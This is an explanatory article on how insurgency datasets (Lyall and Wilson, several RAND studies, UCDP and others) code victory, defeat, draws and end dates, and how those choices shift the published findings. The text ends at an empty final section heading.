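# How conflict datasets code the outcomes of insurgencies, and how far their findings can be trusted

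## What the datasets are and what has been claimed from them

An insurgency is a protracted violent struggle by a non-state group against the current political authority. The group may want independence, greater autonomy or the overthrow of the government. Political scientists call the authority it fights the incumbent, which can be a national government, a colonial power or a foreign occupying army. Most insurgents fight as guerrillas, in small mobile bands that strike and withdraw, avoid open battle, and try to win over at least part of the civilian population. Insurgency overlaps with civil war but is not the same, since the sides in a civil war may field regular armies and fight conventional battles.

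Christopher Paul and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit American research institute, wrote in *Paths to Victory* (2013) that insurgency had been the most common form of armed conflict since at least 1949. They complained that advice on fighting it mostly rested on common sense, a general understanding of history or a handful of well-studied wars. One response to that complaint is the large-N dataset, a table of many wars with one row for each war (N is the number of rows) and one column for each thing the researchers recorded about it. With enough rows, researchers can look for what the winners had in common.

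### From a war to a row

The Huk rebellion in the Philippines is an example of the history that a dataset condenses into one row. The Hukbalahap, or Huks, began as guerrillas fighting the Japanese occupation. The Philippines became independent from the United States in July 1946. A left-wing alliance that included the Huk leader, Luis Taruc, won six seats in the new Congress, but President Manuel Roxas refused to seat its members, and by the end of the year Huks and government forces were fighting openly. The constabulary raided villages and robbed villagers, which helped the rebels. In September 1950 Ramon Magsaysay became defence secretary. He dismissed senior officers, raised soldiers' pay so that they had less reason to loot, offered land to Huks who surrendered, and sent troops into areas the rebels had held undisturbed. Taruc surrendered in 1954, and a few bands held out until 1956.

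A coder has to reduce all this to a case name, two dates, an outcome and a set of predictors, the features that might explain the outcome. Even naming the case means deciding where one rebellion stops and another starts, because the Philippines has had several. The dates are harder to settle. Lyall and Wilson's *Rage against the Machines* (2009) dates the Huk war to 1946–51. *How Insurgencies End* (2010), which Ben Connable and Martin Libicki wrote for RAND, gives 1946–55, and Paul and colleagues, also at RAND, give 1946–56. The recorded length of the war is therefore five, nine or ten years, depending on the dataset. All three record a government victory.

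Lyall and Wilson record about a dozen features of each war as predictors of its outcome. One variable is 1 if the incumbent was a foreign occupier and 0 otherwise, so the Huk war is coded 0. Another runs from 0 to 2, with one point if the insurgents had material aid from abroad and one if they had a refuge in a neighbouring country. Others measure how democratic the incumbent was, its share of world military and economic power, and the war zone's altitude and distance from the capital. Several of these values come from the year before the fighting, so that the war cannot have altered them. For the Huk war that year is 1945, when the Philippines was not yet independent, so coders must substitute another value or leave the entry blank.

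Paul and colleagues code wars in more detail, dividing each into phases and recording nearly 300 factors. They split the Huk war into three phases. The government loses the first (1946–49), wins the second (1949–50) largely through the rebels' mistakes, and wins the third under Magsaysay. The predictors change along with the results. In the first phase the state is an anocracy, a regime with democratic institutions but little real democracy, and its forces use more coercion than the rebels do. By the third it has held free elections and the army is trying to win over the villagers. If a dataset had only one entry per war for how the government treated civilians, its coders would have to choose between the looting constabulary of 1948 and the reformed army of 1951.

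Connable and Libicki got their values by surveying analysts and research assistants at RAND, most of whom already knew the region or conflict they were assigned. The respondents answered one list of questions in the spring of 2006 and another that autumn. Connable and Libicki then converted the answers to common scales such as high, medium and low. Where nobody knew the answer well, they set some values towards the middle of the scale. The finished table does not distinguish documented facts from considered guesses.

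### The main collections

Five other collections, or families of collections, often appear alongside these three or underlie them. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin built theirs to study why civil wars break out. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden and the Correlates of War project keep general records of armed conflict that other researchers use. Ivan Arreguín-Toft collected conflicts in which one side had at least a tenfold advantage in power, to study why strong powers lose to weak ones. Paul and colleagues published a 30-case study in 2010, which their later set of 71 cases largely replaces.

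| Collection | Period | Cases | Maker | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyall and Wilson | 1800–2005 | 286 | Two academics | Explain why incumbents win less often than they did |
| RAND, 89 cases | Wars begun 1934–2004, coded in 2006 | 89 | Connable and Libicki, for US Marine Corps intelligence | Describe how insurgencies end |
| RAND, 30 cases | 1978–2008 | 30 | Paul and colleagues, 2010 | Test advice on counterinsurgency |
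| RAND, 71 cases | 1944–2010 | 71 | Paul and colleagues, 2013, for the US Secretary of Defense's office | Repeat and widen the 30-case tests |
| Fearon and Laitin | 1945–1999 | 127 | Two academics | Explain why civil wars begin |
| UCDP | Mainly since 1945 | Depends on version | Uppsala University | General record of armed conflicts |
| Correlates of War | Nineteenth century onwards | Depends on version | Academic project | General record of wars and of state power |
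| Arreguín-Toft | Since 1816 | 197 | One academic | Explain why strong powers lose |

The datasets share many wars, so when two of these studies agree, part of the agreement comes from counting the same cases. For their study of how insurgencies end, Connable and Libicki started with 127 conflicts that Fearon and Laitin had listed to study how wars start. They added more recent wars and a few others, and dropped 51 that they thought too unlike the insurgencies they wanted to understand. Lyall and Wilson drew on four datasets, including ones from Fearon and Laitin, UCDP and Correlates of War, and used military encyclopaedias for the years before 1945. Their table includes 76 per cent of Fearon and Laitin's cases and the same share of UCDP's, though 135 of its 286 wars appear in none of the four datasets.

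Each dataset also has criteria for including a war, usually a minimum number of deaths. Lyall and Wilson include only wars in which the rebels fought mainly as guerrillas.

### How to read the numbers

The simplest tool is the cross-tabulation, a table of counts. The researcher sorts the wars by one feature, sorts them again by outcome, and compares. Connable and Libicki did this for terrain:

| Outcome | Hilly or difficult terrain | Flat or easy terrain |
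|---|---|---|
| Government won | 16 | 12 |
| Mixed | 10 | 9 |
| Government lost | 19 | 7 |
| Still going on | 9 | 7 |

In RAND's 89-case study, among wars with a clear winner, governments lost 19 of 35 in difficult terrain (54 per cent) and 7 of 19 in easy terrain (37 per cent). Across all 89 wars, the shares fall to 35 and 20 per cent. As a rough rule for samples of this size, Connable and Libicki look for a gap of about 20 percentage points before being confident that it reflects more than chance. Both gaps are smaller than that, so they treat the difference as possibly insignificant.

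A cross-tabulation of this kind compares outcomes by one feature at a time. If mountainous countries also tend to be poor, the table cannot separate the effect of mountains from the effect of poverty. Researchers usually address this with regression. They choose a formula that predicts a war's outcome from a set of predictors, and a computer finds the weights that best fit the recorded outcomes. Each weight, called a regression coefficient, is the change in the prediction when one predictor rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

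Lyall and Wilson's simplest model has a single predictor, M, which is 0 for wars before armies mechanised and 1 for wars afterwards; they put the change at 1917. If p is the chance that the incumbent wins, their published estimates give

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.40 − 1.90 × M

The odds of a win are p / (1 − p). The formula gives the incumbent an 80 per cent chance of winning when M is 0 and a 38 per cent chance when M is 1. The coefficient is −1.90, which means that incumbents did worse in the later period, with their odds falling to about 15 per cent of what they had been. When Lyall and Wilson add eight more predictors, including foreign support for the rebels and the incumbent's power, the coefficient changes only to −1.77.

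Any such figure is an estimate from a limited number of wars, and a confidence interval shows how imprecise it is. The method used to calculate a 95 per cent interval would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study, if the model's assumptions held. For the years 1918–2005, Lyall and Wilson divided armies into four groups by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle. The least mechanised group had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanised had between 11 and 108. Compared with the least mechanised group, the most mechanised was associated with a 50 per cent lower chance of victory, with an interval from 7 to 89 per cent. For foreign occupiers the figure was 59 per cent, with an interval from 27 to 86. Both intervals exclude zero, so within that model the direction is fairly secure. The size is much less certain, since the first interval runs from a small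 drop in the chance of victory to a nearly total one.

These tools can show that two things are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together, but not that one causes the other, meaning that changing it would change the other. Mechanisation spread through the world's armies in the same decades that nationalism spread, empires broke up and more states became democracies, and any of these might account for the incumbents' decline. Lyall and Wilson discuss five rival explanations and call their before-and-after variable a "blunt indicator". Regression can adjust only for factors that have been measured. Partly for that reason, they also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04, one heavily mechanised and one lightly, to see whether the vehicles kept soldiers from learning about the people around them.

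### The regularities

The most common claim is that outside help favours insurgents. Connable and Libicki report that rebels with a state sponsor won more often than they lost, and that rebels seldom survive without sanctuary, meaning territory where they can rest and organise out of the incumbent's reach. They add that sanctuary in a neighbouring state is associated with victory only where the host gives it willingly. Lyall and Wilson find the same broad pattern for aid and sanctuary combined, both before and after 1918.

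Connable and Libicki write that an insurgency is crippled and usually loses when its sponsor withdraws, and they rank this among their most statistically robust findings. Paul and colleagues found that counterinsurgents who won had always substantially reduced the rebels' supply of recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and refuge, whether it came from abroad or from the local population.

The best-known claims about incumbents are Lyall and Wilson's. They report that great powers won nearly 81 per cent of their counterinsurgency wars before the First World War and 40 per cent after it, while other states' success rate fell from 80 per cent to 33. In the later period, more mechanised armies did worse than less mechanised ones, and foreign occupiers did worse than governments fighting at home. Lyall and Wilson find no such disadvantage for occupiers in the wars before 1918, and they take this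 as a sign that mass nationalism explains the later one.

Other claims concern how long insurgencies last and how each side fights. The median insurgency in RAND's 89-case study lasted ten years, and the government's chances of winning rose slightly the longer the war went on, though Connable and Libicki call the relationship weak. Rebels who killed civilians indiscriminately tended to lose. Governments that relied on force alone also tended to lose. Paul and colleagues count 23 defeats among the 33 governments that combined escalating repression with collective punishment. They also drew up a scorecard of 15 good practices and 11 bad ones. In the 59 wars they thought comparable, every government with more good practices than bad in the decisive phase won, and every government with more bad than good lost.

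The two RAND teams differ on how far such results apply beyond the wars studied. Paul and colleagues accept that every insurgency is unique but argue that the differences do not matter at this level of analysis, though they allow that the way to carry out a good practice varies from place to place. Connable and Libicki are more cautious. They write that general findings from past cases "should not be taken as prescriptions for upcoming or ongoing operations". Expecting a particular war to last ten years because the median is ten years would, they say, be an ecological fallacy, the error of inferring what will happen to one member of a group from the group's average.

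As the Tamil Tigers collapsed in Sri Lanka in 2009, Connable and Libicki used the pattern of earlier government victories to sketch what would most likely follow: long negotiations, amnesties, political engagement and at least one violent splinter group, perhaps over another five to ten years. They labelled the accompanying chart hypothetical. Four years later, Paul and colleagues listed the war in their table as having ended in 2009.

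## How victory, defeat and draws are coded

The Sri Lankan army crushed the Tamil Tigers in battle, so their war is easy to label. Connable and Libicki write that less clear endings are frequent and that any label for one is open to dispute. In their example, a government grants rebels an amnesty and then lets a party linked to them into ordinary politics. The rebels have stopped fighting without taking power, but they can now compete for it. Researchers must still label such a war, and every later comparison between winners and losers depends on the label.

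### Three coding rules

Lyall and Wilson code each war as a win, draw or loss for the incumbent. The incumbent wins if it defeats the rebels militarily and destroys their organisation, or if the war ends without political concessions to them. Their examples include Argentina's defeat of the ERP, a left-wing guerrilla group, in 1973–77, and Britain's victory in the second Boer War of 1899–1902.

Lyall and Wilson code a war as a draw when the incumbent had to grant some but not all of the rebels' demands. Their draws include the wars in Colombia, where the rebel group M-19 disbanded as a fighting force and became a political party, and in Djibouti, where rebels from the Afar minority disbanded and two of their leaders joined the cabinet. They would also code a grant of regional autonomy as a draw. They code a war as a loss if the incumbent grants independence or otherwise gives in to all or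 nearly all of the demands. Their losses include the United States in Vietnam, the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and Britain in Aden.

This rule works well when a war ends in a bargain or a surrender. It is harder to apply when rebels seize a region and the government neither recovers it nor recognises its independence. Because the government has made no concession, a literal reading of the rule would count the war as a government win, although few coders would record it that way.

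Connable and Libicki use four classes:

- **Government loss.** The rebels overthrow the government, break away with territory, win a marked recognition of minority or property rights, or achieve some other dramatic political success.
- **Government victory.** The government destroys the rebels' fighting force, their political structure or both. It can also win through legitimate political channels, which usually requires some concessions.
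- **Mixed.** The war ends in a stalemate or a negotiated settlement, and both sides gain something.
- **Inconclusive or ongoing.** The war has no clear winner or no clear end.

A war that involves concessions can fall into any of the first three classes. A large concession on minority rights can make the war a government loss, a moderate one makes it mixed, and a small one still allows a government victory. Connable and Libicki acknowledge that they drew a "fine line" between victories and mixed outcomes, but they don't say how large a concession must be to cross it.

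*Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (Paul, Clarke and Grill 2010), RAND's 30-case study, has the most explicit coding rule of the three. A government did not win if it lost power before the conflict ended or lost sovereignty over the region where the rebels fought. A government that kept both won outright if it made no major concessions, such as sharing power, giving up territory or otherwise yielding to the rebels' demands. If it did make major concessions, the study codes the outcome as mixed.

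In the third step, the analyst in charge of the case decides which side did better in a mixed ending. The same analyst decides what makes a concession major. Paul, Clarke and Grill's table records the war only as a government win or a government loss, but their written case histories still describe mixed endings as mixed.

The first question can produce surprising labels. Paul, Clarke and Grill code the Contra war in Nicaragua (1981–90) as a government loss, although the Contras never captured the capital and the left-wing Sandinista government lost power in an election.

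Applied to the same endings, the three rules give these results:

| How the war ends | Lyall and Wilson | RAND, 89 cases | RAND, 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government destroys the rebels and concedes nothing | Win | Government victory | Win |
| Government survives, rebels disarm and share power | Draw | Usually mixed | Mixed, then a win or loss at the analyst's discretion |
| Rebels hold a region that the government never recognises | Unclear | Government loss | Not an outright win |
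| Rebels overthrow the government | Loss | Government loss | Loss |
| Fighting continues | Left out | Inconclusive or ongoing | Left out |

The rules agree when one side wins completely. They differ most over settlements, which are common enough to change the totals.

### What the choice does to the totals

Paul, Clarke and Grill report 8 government wins and 22 government losses. A note to their list of cases adds that nine of the losses were mixed endings that favoured the insurgents, and one of the wins was a mixed ending that favoured the government. Counting the mixed endings separately gives 7 government wins, 13 insurgent wins and 10 mixed outcomes, so a third of the 30 codes rest on an analyst's judgement about which side came out ahead.

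The same 30 wars support very different success rates, depending on what happens to those ten:

| Treatment of the ten mixed endings | Government success | Insurgent success |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' decisions, as published | 8 of 30 (27%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Kept as a separate class | 7 of 30 (23%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Left out | 7 of 20 (35%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| All given to the government | 17 of 30 (57%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
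| All given to the insurgents | 7 of 30 (23%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |

The fourth row has some basis, because in a mixed ending the government is usually still in power and the country is still intact. A government that began the war close to collapse might call that success. The published figure of 22 losses is near the other extreme, because the analysts decided nine of the ten mixed endings in the insurgents' favour.

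In RAND's 89-case study the main problem is the denominator, the number of wars by which one divides. Connable and Libicki count 28 government victories, 26 government losses, 19 mixed outcomes and 16 wars that had not concluded. Insurgents won 26 times, but the base rate, meaning the share of cases that ended in a given way, can be any of these:

| Wars counted | Insurgents won | Government won |
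|---|---|---|
| All 89 | 29% | 31% |
| The 73 that had finished | 36% | 38% |
| The 54 with a clear winner | 48% | 52% |

All three percentages are correct, but each covers a different set of wars. The first row is the weakest guide to how insurgencies end because it counts every unfinished war as one the insurgents have not won. The last row applies only to wars with a clear winner, and nobody knows in advance which wars those will be. The middle row is the best guide to how often rebels win outright, provided that unfinished wars will end in much the same way as finished ones. If mixed outcomes also count as successes for the insurgents, because they gained something, the insurgents' success rate in finished wars rises from 36 to 62 per cent.

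Several of the study's best-known findings depend on the last row. Connable and Libicki report that, among decided cases, insurgents with a state sponsor won by two to one. Fewer than two-thirds of all sponsored insurgents won, because some of their wars ended in settlements and others were still going on.

Connable and Libicki also write that anocracies win "about 15 percent of all contests". Their counts for anocracies are one win, seven losses and eight mixed or ongoing wars. One win is 6 per cent of all 16 wars and 12.5 per cent of the eight decided ones. Only dividing the one win by the seven losses gives 14 per cent, so the published figure looks like a ratio of wins to losses mislabelled as a share.

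Lyall and Wilson avoid the problem of unfinished wars by leaving them out. The chart that opens their article shows incumbents winning less and less often, but it counts draws as losses, according to its note. The percentages they quote beside it, such as the great powers' 40 per cent after the First World War, are shares of wars won. The other 60 per cent includes draws as well as losses, so it is not the share of wars that insurgents won. Lyall and Wilson are open about this, and describe the trend as a growing inability to defeat insurgents or avoid meeting some of their demands.

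Their statistical model shows roughly how much of the difference consists of draws. It is an ordered regression, which treats loss, draw and win as three steps on one ladder. The formula given earlier for the chance of a win, p, has a companion for the chance q that the incumbent at least avoids outright defeat:

log(q / (1 − q)) = 2.37 − 1.90 × M

M is again 0 before armies mechanised and 1 afterwards. The chance of a draw is q − p, and the chance of a loss is 1 − q. The two formulas together give these estimates:

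| | Before mechanisation | After mechanisation |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent wins | 80% | 38% |
| Draw | 11% | 24% |
| Incumbent loses | 9% | 38% |

These are fitted values, not counts of wars. They suggest that in the later period the incumbent lost outright about as often as it won, and that roughly a quarter of wars ended with neither result. Incumbents also did worse by the more lenient standard of avoiding outright defeat, which they managed in about nine wars out of ten in the earlier period and about six out of ten in the later one.

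### The same war under two codes

The 30 wars all come from RAND's list of 89, so it is possible to see how two teams at the same institute labelled the same events. In Fabius Maximus' *A look at the history of victories over insurgents*, a blog post, the author quotes an appendix that Libicki wrote for an earlier RAND study in 2008. Libicki looked there at wars in which foreign powers intervened on the government's side, and he named seven that ended in a mixed settlement. Five of them are also in the 30-case study:

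| War | Libicki, 2008 | Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| El Salvador, 1979–92 | Mixed | Government win |
| Tajikistan, 1992–97 | Mixed | Government loss |
| Bosnia, 1992–95 | Mixed | Government loss |
| Cambodia, 1978–92 | Mixed | Government loss |
| Congo, 1998–2003 | Mixed | Government loss |

The codes in the left column are second-hand and date from two years before Connable and Libicki's fuller account of the 89 wars. The table also overstates the disagreement. The analysts had coded ten of the 30 wars as mixed before they had to choose a side, and all five wars in the table could be among those ten. The two teams may have interpreted the events the same way and differed only in how many outcome labels they allowed.

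Even so, the forced choice is hard to reproduce. The analysts coded the war in El Salvador as a government win and the war in Tajikistan as a government loss. In El Salvador, the government stayed in office, and the rebels laid down their arms and became a legal party. In Tajikistan, the president also stayed in office, but the peace agreement promised the opposition 30 per cent of government posts. Both codes may be reasonable, since the Tajik opposition was guaranteed a share of power and the Salvadoran rebels had to win theirs at elections. But the written rule does not specify how large a share of power the opposition must gain for the outcome to count as a government loss, so another analyst could follow the rule and reverse either code.

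The difference can also change what the wars appear to show. According to Fabius Maximus, Libicki found that governments with direct foreign military help had no better a record of wins and losses than those without significant help, but their wars more often ended in a mixed settlement, perhaps because an outside army can save a government without being able to defeat its enemies. Two-way codes would hide this pattern because they have no category for mixed settlements. In the five wars above, a researcher using them would see foreign help followed by four defeats and one victory, and might conclude that foreign help leads governments to lose.

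### Military and political victory

Lyall and Wilson do not code outcomes using military indicators such as the ratio of casualties on the two sides or the pace of rebel recruitment. Accurate figures are hard to get, but their main reason is that a government can win nearly every battle and still lose what it was fighting for, since guerrillas mostly compete for influence over the population and can succeed by outlasting the incumbent or maintaining a credible threat of future uprisings.

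Connable and Libicki cite a definition of defeat, from Gordon McCormick and two co-authors, that is based on a side's ability to fight. Under this definition, a side is defeated when it can no longer mobilise and use people and resources against its opponent, whether or not anyone later meets its demands.

In Algeria, the military and political results of the war differed. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began fighting French rule in 1954. Connable and Libicki write that France ostensibly defeated the FLN in the 1950s, but Algeria was independent by 1962. Lyall and Wilson cite the FLN as an example of rebels who were ineffective militarily but won politically, through their influence on opinion in France. The war counts as a French loss under all three rules, because the territory became independent and the war's recorded end is the year of independence. The political result is easy to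 code, but that code is misleading as a record of what happened on the battlefield.

Britain had suppressed the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya well before it lifted the state of emergency in 1959, and Kenya became independent only in 1963. Fabius Maximus reports that Libicki coded Kenya as a government win. Connable and Libicki implies the same code, because it groups Kenya with six other African wars over colonial or white-minority rule and counts one government victory and six government defeats among the seven. In the six wars other than Kenya's, the rulers whom the rebels opposed gave up power within two years of the war's recorded end, so the one victory is almost certainly Kenya.

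Kenya's outcome code depends on the war's end date, which is chosen separately. Both RAND lists that include Kenya end the war in 1956. Britain was still in control then, so by the first question in the 30-case rule it did not lose. If the case ran to 1963, the answer would be the opposite.

Lyall and Wilson's rule is also hard to apply to Kenya. Britain destroyed the Mau Mau's ability to fight, which satisfies the first half of Lyall and Wilson's definition of a win. But they also accept that fear of another uprising can force an incumbent to make concessions to rebels it has defeated. Before coding the outcome, the coder therefore has to judge whether the Mau Mau caused Britain to leave or whether it would have left anyway, as it left many colonies that had no rebellion.

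The conflict in Northern Ireland ended in a settlement that each side could present as a success. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, the province stayed in the United Kingdom, which the Provisional IRA had fought for nearly 30 years to prevent. The agreement also set up a power-sharing government, in which Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, later held office. Lyall and Wilson treat power-sharing as a typical concession, so their rule points to a draw. Under the 30-case rule, the outcome is mixed and the analyst decides the final code.

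The 89-case material is inconsistent about how the Northern Ireland conflict ended. Connable and Libicki discuss it in their section on mixed outcomes, where they describe a stalemate that both sides recognised. Elsewhere they use the Real IRA, a group that broke away after the agreement, to illustrate how "defeated" insurgencies can splinter. According to Fabius Maximus, Libicki coded the conflict as a government win in 2008. Stalemate and government win are both reasonable descriptions, since the IRA failed to get a united Ireland and Britain failed to destroy the IRA, but the table can hold only one of them.

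A war that ends in a negotiated settlement can still be coded as a government defeat. Connable and Libicki list South Africa with Northern Ireland among the wars that ended in negotiated settlements, but count it as a government defeat in their tally of African wars. The white-minority government negotiated its own replacement by majority rule. A coder could therefore call the outcome mixed, based on how the war ended, or a government loss, based on who governed afterwards.

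If victory is defined in purely political terms, and the definition is taken far enough, governments hardly ever win. Connable and Libicki argue that insurgencies grow out of social, economic and political grievances, and that a government must deal with these to win a lasting victory. They then note that one could argue that insurgents, or at least the people they represent, win every clearly decided case. A government that redistributes land to end a peasant revolt has given the peasants what they wanted, even if it has killed every rebel. Connable and Libicki do not code wars this way, and a dataset that did would have almost no variation left to study. A political definition therefore has to count reforms that a government chooses in order to weaken the rebels differently from concessions that the rebels force on it, although the same law can be both.

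The results also depend on whose victory the coder is recording. Fabius Maximus looked at how often foreign armies defeat insurgents, and found four such victories among the 21 wars with direct foreign intervention in Libicki's list. Libicki treats Malaya, Kenya and Northern Ireland as wins for the government in place, which was British, and not as foreign interventions. Counting those three as foreign victories would raise the rate from 4 of 21 (19 per cent) to 7 of 24 (29 per cent). A consistent coder would then also have to add the colonial wars that European armies lost, including France's in Algeria and Portugal's in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau, and the rate would fall again.

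### Who decides, and whether others would agree

Connable and Libicki acknowledge that much depends on judgement. They write that a subjective question generally requires a subjective answer, and that this leaves the study open to legitimate criticism. They are less clear about who made the judgements. According to the chapter on outcomes, each researcher determined the result of the case he or she had studied. In the introduction and the appendix on method, however, the outcomes seem to have been decided first, on the basis of "our assessment", before analysts received the cases and filled in the other variables.

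If one or two people assigned all 89 outcomes, they may have been wrong about particular wars, but their errors are likely to be consistent. Nine researchers took part in the surveys behind the dataset, and if each of them coded their own cases, similar settlements in Africa and Latin America could have received different codes because different people handled them. A researcher comparing the two continents might then mistake this inconsistency for a real difference in how the wars ended.

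The usual check is to have two people code the same cases separately and see how often they agree. The raw percentage can overstate how reliable the coding is, because some agreement happens by chance. Two coders who assigned labels at random, in the proportions of the 30-case study (8 wins and 22 losses), would be expected to agree on (8/30)² + (22/30)², or about 61 per cent, of cases. Agreement on 80 per cent would be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Researchers therefore usually report a corrected figure, such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for complete agreement.

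In the 30-case study, a single analyst decided which side to credit with each mixed ending, so the procedure produced no second opinion to compare. If another analyst, working from the same facts, gave the government three of the nine mixed endings that went to the insurgents, the government's wins would rise from 8 to 11 and its success rate from 27 to 37 per cent.

### Are two labels better than three?

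Paul and colleagues kept two outcome labels in their later 71-case study, so the choice between two labels and three affects those results too. One argument for two labels is that Paul, Clarke and Grill wanted to find what goes with success in counterinsurgency, so they had to decide whether the government succeeded in each war. Another is that two labels allow a clear test. If someone claims that a certain practice brings victory, every war in which a government used it and lost counts against the claim. With a large middle category, a supporter can treat a settlement as a partial success. Splitting 30 wars three ways also leaves small groups, of 7, 13 and 10, in which one unusual war can change a percentage a great deal.

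Dividing outcomes only into wins and everything else also avoids any assumption about where draws belong on a scale. Lyall and Wilson use three labels, and their ordered model assumes that a draw lies between a loss and a win and that each predictor shifts outcomes by the same amount at every point on the scale. They make a stronger assumption when they compare Britain's average outcome, 1.51, with the 1.21 average of all other incumbents, because averaging treats two draws as equal to one win and one loss. They point out that their model cannot represent a factor that makes draws more likely and both wins and losses less likely. Foreign intervention looks like such a factor in Libicki's findings.

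Two-way coding requires analysts to call each mixed ending a win or a loss before the statistical analysis, so the results don't reflect how uncertain those calls were. Paul, Clarke and Grill report that factors common to all 30 cases were enough to explain every outcome, without considering the peculiarities of individual wars. But ten of those outcomes were judgements about who had done better out of a compromise, made by analysts who also knew how the government had fought. The perfect match is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if all 30 endings had been clear. It would be more convincing if the same factors also separated the 7 outright government wins from the 13 outright insurgent wins, with the ten compromises set aside.

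Lyall and Wilson tested whether the coding of draws affected their results. They reran their analysis twice, first grouping draws with defeats and then with wins, and they report that the results were consistent with those from three separate labels. Their finding that mechanised armies do worse therefore does not depend on how draws are coded, although the percentage of wars that incumbents "fail" to win does.

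Other findings are less robust because they depend on how success is defined. Zhukov, who built a dataset of counterinsurgency wars from 1804 to 2004, tried two definitions. Under the lenient one, a government succeeds if it contains the rebels' ability to keep up an armed struggle, and by that standard democratic institutions do best. The stricter one also requires the government to assert control over the disputed territory and make it secure. By that standard, the power of the state predicts success far more reliably than whether it is a democracy.

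## When a war counts as over

A coder cannot label a war a win, a loss or a draw until it has ended, and many wars end without anyone declaring them over. In Algeria, the Armed Islamic Group (GIA) fought the government from the early 1990s. RAND's 30-case study dates the end of that war to 2004 and records a government win. UCDP dates the end of the GIA's fight to 2003 and records no winner, because deaths had fallen below its threshold (Kreutz 2021, *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook*). The GIA still made occasional attacks in 2004 and 2005, and by 2010 its remaining members had joined another group that was still fighting.

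### Unfinished wars and missing wars

A case is censored if it is in the data but researchers have not yet observed its ending, and truncated if it is missing from the data because of a rule or a limit of the record.

Two RAND datasets differ in how they treat the war that the Taliban began after losing power in Afghanistan in 2001. Connable and Libicki collected their data in 2006 and coded the war as ongoing, which makes it a censored case. They knew that about five years of fighting had not settled the war, but not who would win. Paul, Clarke and Grill included only wars that had finished by 2008, which truncated their sample and left this war out of their 30 cases. Readers cannot tell from their table alone how many other wars are missing for the same reason.

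Unfinished wars have become more common. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts 65 active conflicts in 2025, including some between states, the highest number since 1946. Quinn and Hauenstein (2023), in *Global Termination and Recurrence Macro Trends*, find that since 2010 the rate at which civil wars end has been 25 per cent lower than in 1990–2009, and the rate at which they restart 44 per cent higher. A dataset limited to finished wars therefore omits a larger share of recent wars than of wars from the 1990s.

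### Three ways to close a case

A settlement provides a date for the end of a war, but fighting may continue after it. If the fighting lasts some months more and the next year is quiet, UCDP records the war as ended by the settlement but may give an end date later than the signing.

Coders can also date the end of a war from the collapse of one side, and the date is clearer when that side is the government. McCormick and his co-authors, whom Connable and Libicki cite, found that losing governments fall apart faster and faster, while losing insurgencies decline more and more slowly. By the time an insurgency ends, many observers assume that it ended long before. Connable and Libicki estimate that an insurgency which turns decisively at about year ten typically fades out by year 16, so two coders could date the same government victory six years apart.

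The third method is to count deaths. UCDP treats a conflict as active in any calendar year in which fighting between a government and an organised opponent over territory or political power kills at least 25 people. A run of active years is an episode, which ends when a year has fewer than 25 deaths. If the fighting later reaches 25 deaths in a year again, UCDP opens a new episode of the same conflict. The main advantage of this method is that any two people with the same casualty figures will reach the same answer, but it counts a year with 24 deaths as peace.

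Different thresholds and definitions can also shift a war's recorded end by years. *How and When Armed Conflicts End* (Kreutz 2010) compares UCDP's data with a list of civil wars by the political scientist Nicholas Sambanis. Sambanis codes the Ugandan war as ending in victory in 1986, while UCDP records fighting in the same episode until 1991.

### Wars that fade

UCDP assigns each ending one of six codes, based on the last active year and the first inactive one. Kreutz counted the endings up to 2012 in *Civil War Outcomes and a Durable Peace* (2015), a briefing paper for the German development institute IDOS. The table compares those counts with the codes in the 2021 edition.

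| Code | Meaning | Endings, 1946–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Peace agreement | The main parties settle the dispute or a central part of it | 42 (12%) |
| Ceasefire | The parties stop fighting but leave the dispute unresolved | 45 (13%) |
| Government victory | The government defeats or eliminates the rebels | 124 (35%), with rebel victories |
| Rebel victory | The rebels oust the government or defeat it | Counted in the row above |
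| Low activity | Fighting continues but kills fewer than 25 people a year | 146 (41%), with the row below |
| Actor ceases to exist | One party dissolves or turns into a different one | Counted in the row above |

The briefing paper also mentions 15 conflicts in which fighting stopped when talks began and the agreement came years later. The four counts in the table add up to the total of 357, so those 15 must be included in one of them.

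The most common ending therefore has no victor and no agreement. Kreutz lists several reasons why deaths might fall below 25. The army may have nearly beaten the rebels, or the rebels may be exploring talks, reorganising, fighting one another or turning to non-violent methods. The dataset does not record which of these happened. The last code can also end an entry while the war continues. In El Salvador, several rebel groups formed an alliance in 1981, and UCDP ended the old groups' entries because a new actor had replaced them.

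The original edition, which UCDP published in 2010, had a single code for victory by either side. Someone counting insurgent wins has to use the later codes, which distinguish government from rebel victories, or look up the winners separately.

Datasets without a code for wars that fade out have to record them under another outcome. Sambanis allows only victory, truce and settlement. Kreutz could confidently match 71 wars between Sambanis's list and UCDP's. UCDP gives 14 of these no clear outcome, and Sambanis codes nine of the 14 as victories. If the same proportion held for all 146 unclear endings in UCDP's data, the share of victories would rise from 35 to about 61 per cent. *Civil War Termination* (2013) reports that earlier codings always found victory more common than negotiated settlement, and that one often-cited estimate put victories at two-thirds of civil wars. Fourteen wars are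 too few to establish the true share, but they suggest that much of the gap between UCDP's 35 per cent and the two-thirds estimate comes from which outcomes a dataset allows.

The choice of unit also affects how long victories seem to take. According to IDOS, UCDP's victories come after about six months of fighting on average and its peace agreements after almost five years. Only nine of these victories came in conflicts that had lasted five years or more. In RAND's 89-case study, 36 of the 54 wars with a clear winner were still going after six years. UCDP includes coup attempts, which RAND excludes, and it splits a long war into separate episodes wherever there is a quiet year. A long insurgency that the government slowly wears down can be coded as a victory in RAND's data and as low activity in UCDP's, as the GIA's was. The claim that long civil wars almost never end in victory therefore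 depends partly on UCDP's definitions.

### What a window leaves out

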